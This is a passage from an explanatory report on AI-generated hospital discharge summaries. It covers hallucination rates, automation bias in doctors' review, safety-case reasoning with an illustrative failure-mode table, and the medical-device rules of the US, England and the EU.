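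Evidence from real records is less encouraging. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on a tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software. The team collected 706 summaries from seven hospitals, split them into small claims, and ran an automatic hallucination detector. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in the main set of 671 summaries, or about seven per summary.

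The figure is a rate of automatic flags, not of errors that doctors confirmed. The detector's labels matched doctors' labels on 97% of claims in a validation set of only 295 claims from five summaries, which leaves about nine disagreements. If the same share of claims were mislabeled elsewhere, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms and nearer 15% if all were missed errors. Five summaries are too few to tell. A misworded detail also counts as much as a wrong dose in this rate.

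On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another and a good summary leaves most of them out, so Yesil Science may be too harsh in treating this as cherry-picking. The omissions are a problem only if the unused notes contained facts that the next doctor needed.

### Whether doctors catch the remaining errors

The invented splint that one of six doctors left in a draft was a single case, but a larger pilot also raises doubts about human review. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool in Epic's record software across 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-generated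 summaries than of those written by doctors. Yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the summaries that started as AI drafts.

This pattern is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's polished output and overlook its mistakes. It could also arise if the AI drafts contained more errors to begin with. If junior doctors fix half the errors in any draft, a draft with six errors keeps three and a draft with four keeps two, even though the doctors were equally careful with both. To separate the two explanations, researchers could plant the same errors in drafts labelled as written by a doctor or by AI, and compare how many the reviewers find in each.

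At Stony Brook University, reviewers compared model-written and human-written summaries of 60 long hospital stays. They preferred the model's version in 95% of cases and rated it more accurate and complete, according to UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*. Both kinds contained errors, and the researchers found no significant difference in how severe the errors were or how likely they were to cause harm. These results support using such drafts, but a clear, well-organised letter may make a wrong dose look more trustworthy, and reviewers' preferences don't measure how many errors they overlooked.

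In the survey accompanying the Epic evaluation, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. It seems worrying that nearly half would check so little, given how many claims the detector flagged, although Yesil Science presents the 45.9% figure as evidence of scepticism.

Expectations of speed add to the pressure on reviewers. Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* describes a Chicago radiologist who could write an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds and now reviews an AI draft in about 45. One doctor's times don't measure accuracy, but a hospital that plans its staffing around 45 seconds leaves little time for difficult cases. In the Stanford pilot, the time saved was at most 2.9 minutes per doctor and was not statistically significant, although doctors reported less burnout. Careful checking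 may therefore take up much of the time saved by drafting.

Doctors already override many of the drug warnings in hospital software, which suggests that repeated false alarms could lead them to dismiss hallucination warnings too, although there is little evidence on this for generated letters. To counter this, a hospital can have doctors enter the dose of a high-risk drug such as insulin from the chart instead of approving a dose already in the draft. It can also plant known errors in practice letters from time to time and measure how many its doctors find.

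### What a safety case must argue

A safety case is a structured argument, with documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers build one for autonomous machines. The engineers derive safety requirements for each component from the hazards of the whole system. Testers who did not develop the model then check whether it meets its requirements. Someone must approve the case before release, and the operator must keep it up to date while the system is in use.

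The central claim of the discharge system's safety case would be about the errors that remain after every check. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, the software misses 12% of these, and doctors miss 30% of serious errors on average. If the misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.18% of letters leave with a serious error, or about 4 of 2,000 a month. If the errors that the software misses are so plausible that doctors miss them all too, the number rises to 12. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how often doctors catch the errors that the software misses, because their average success on all errors is a poor substitute.

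Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapt a method from engineering called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. In a common version of the method, experts list the ways a system can fail and score each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the scores to decide what to fix first:

| Failure in a letter | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
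|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose that looks ordinary | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Missing clinic visit | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Misspelt street name | 1 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Obvious but fatal overdose | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Difficulty of detection matters in these invented scores because a fluent error scores high on it. But the fatal overdose ranks barely above a misspelling, so the most severe failures need their own limit, as they do with an average loss.

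Severity also depends on how many patients an error affects. Asgari and colleagues use a five-level scale on which an error that could kill one patient is "major" and one that could kill several is "catastrophic". A model that always writes the same wrong dose can affect every patient on that drug, whereas a doctor's slip usually affects one letter. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026), which argues for independent evaluation, reports that clinicians use Epic's chart summaries more than 16 million times a month. At that volume, one serious error per 100,000 summaries would amount to about 160 serious errors a month.

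After release, the hospital has to look for errors among the statements that no check flagged. In the earlier example, 30 of 8,895 unflagged statements were wrong, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about three errors. Staff who reviewed only flagged statements would miss them. The safety case should also state in advance which result would make the hospital stop using the system, because it is harder to agree on a limit once a ward depends on the drafts.

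Before an update, the hospital can run the new version on current records without using its letters, and have staff review where its output differs from the old version's. They need a baseline for how much one version's output varies on the same record. When Bodanki and colleagues had the Epic tool regenerate 385 summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, so many differences between an old and a new version could be ordinary variation. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes a test of whether a model gives consistent output for identical input across runs and hardware.

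### What medical regulators ask for

The requirements for a tool depend on whether it legally counts as a medical device. *Safety principles for medical summarization using generative AI* (Obika, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) proposes building on existing standards and adding methods suited to language models. But a 2024 viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, described in EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, argued that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) safeguards did not clearly cover summaries of patient records.

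Under US law, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. For AI that is a medical device, the FDA lets manufacturers submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes within it need no new application.

In England, the National Health Service has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case. In the European Union, makers of software that qualifies as a medical device must evaluate it clinically and monitor it after release. The AI Act's robustness duties for such products will not apply until August 2028.

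Some tools reach doctors without a separate purchasing decision. IdemLabs cites a survey in which 80% of US hospitals that used AI had models from their health-record supplier, and notes that some suppliers add AI features through routine updates. A hospital may then have no obvious moment to demand a safety case. The US exclusion also depends on a doctor being able to review a recommendation, which is weaker than requiring evidence that doctors find the errors in practice.
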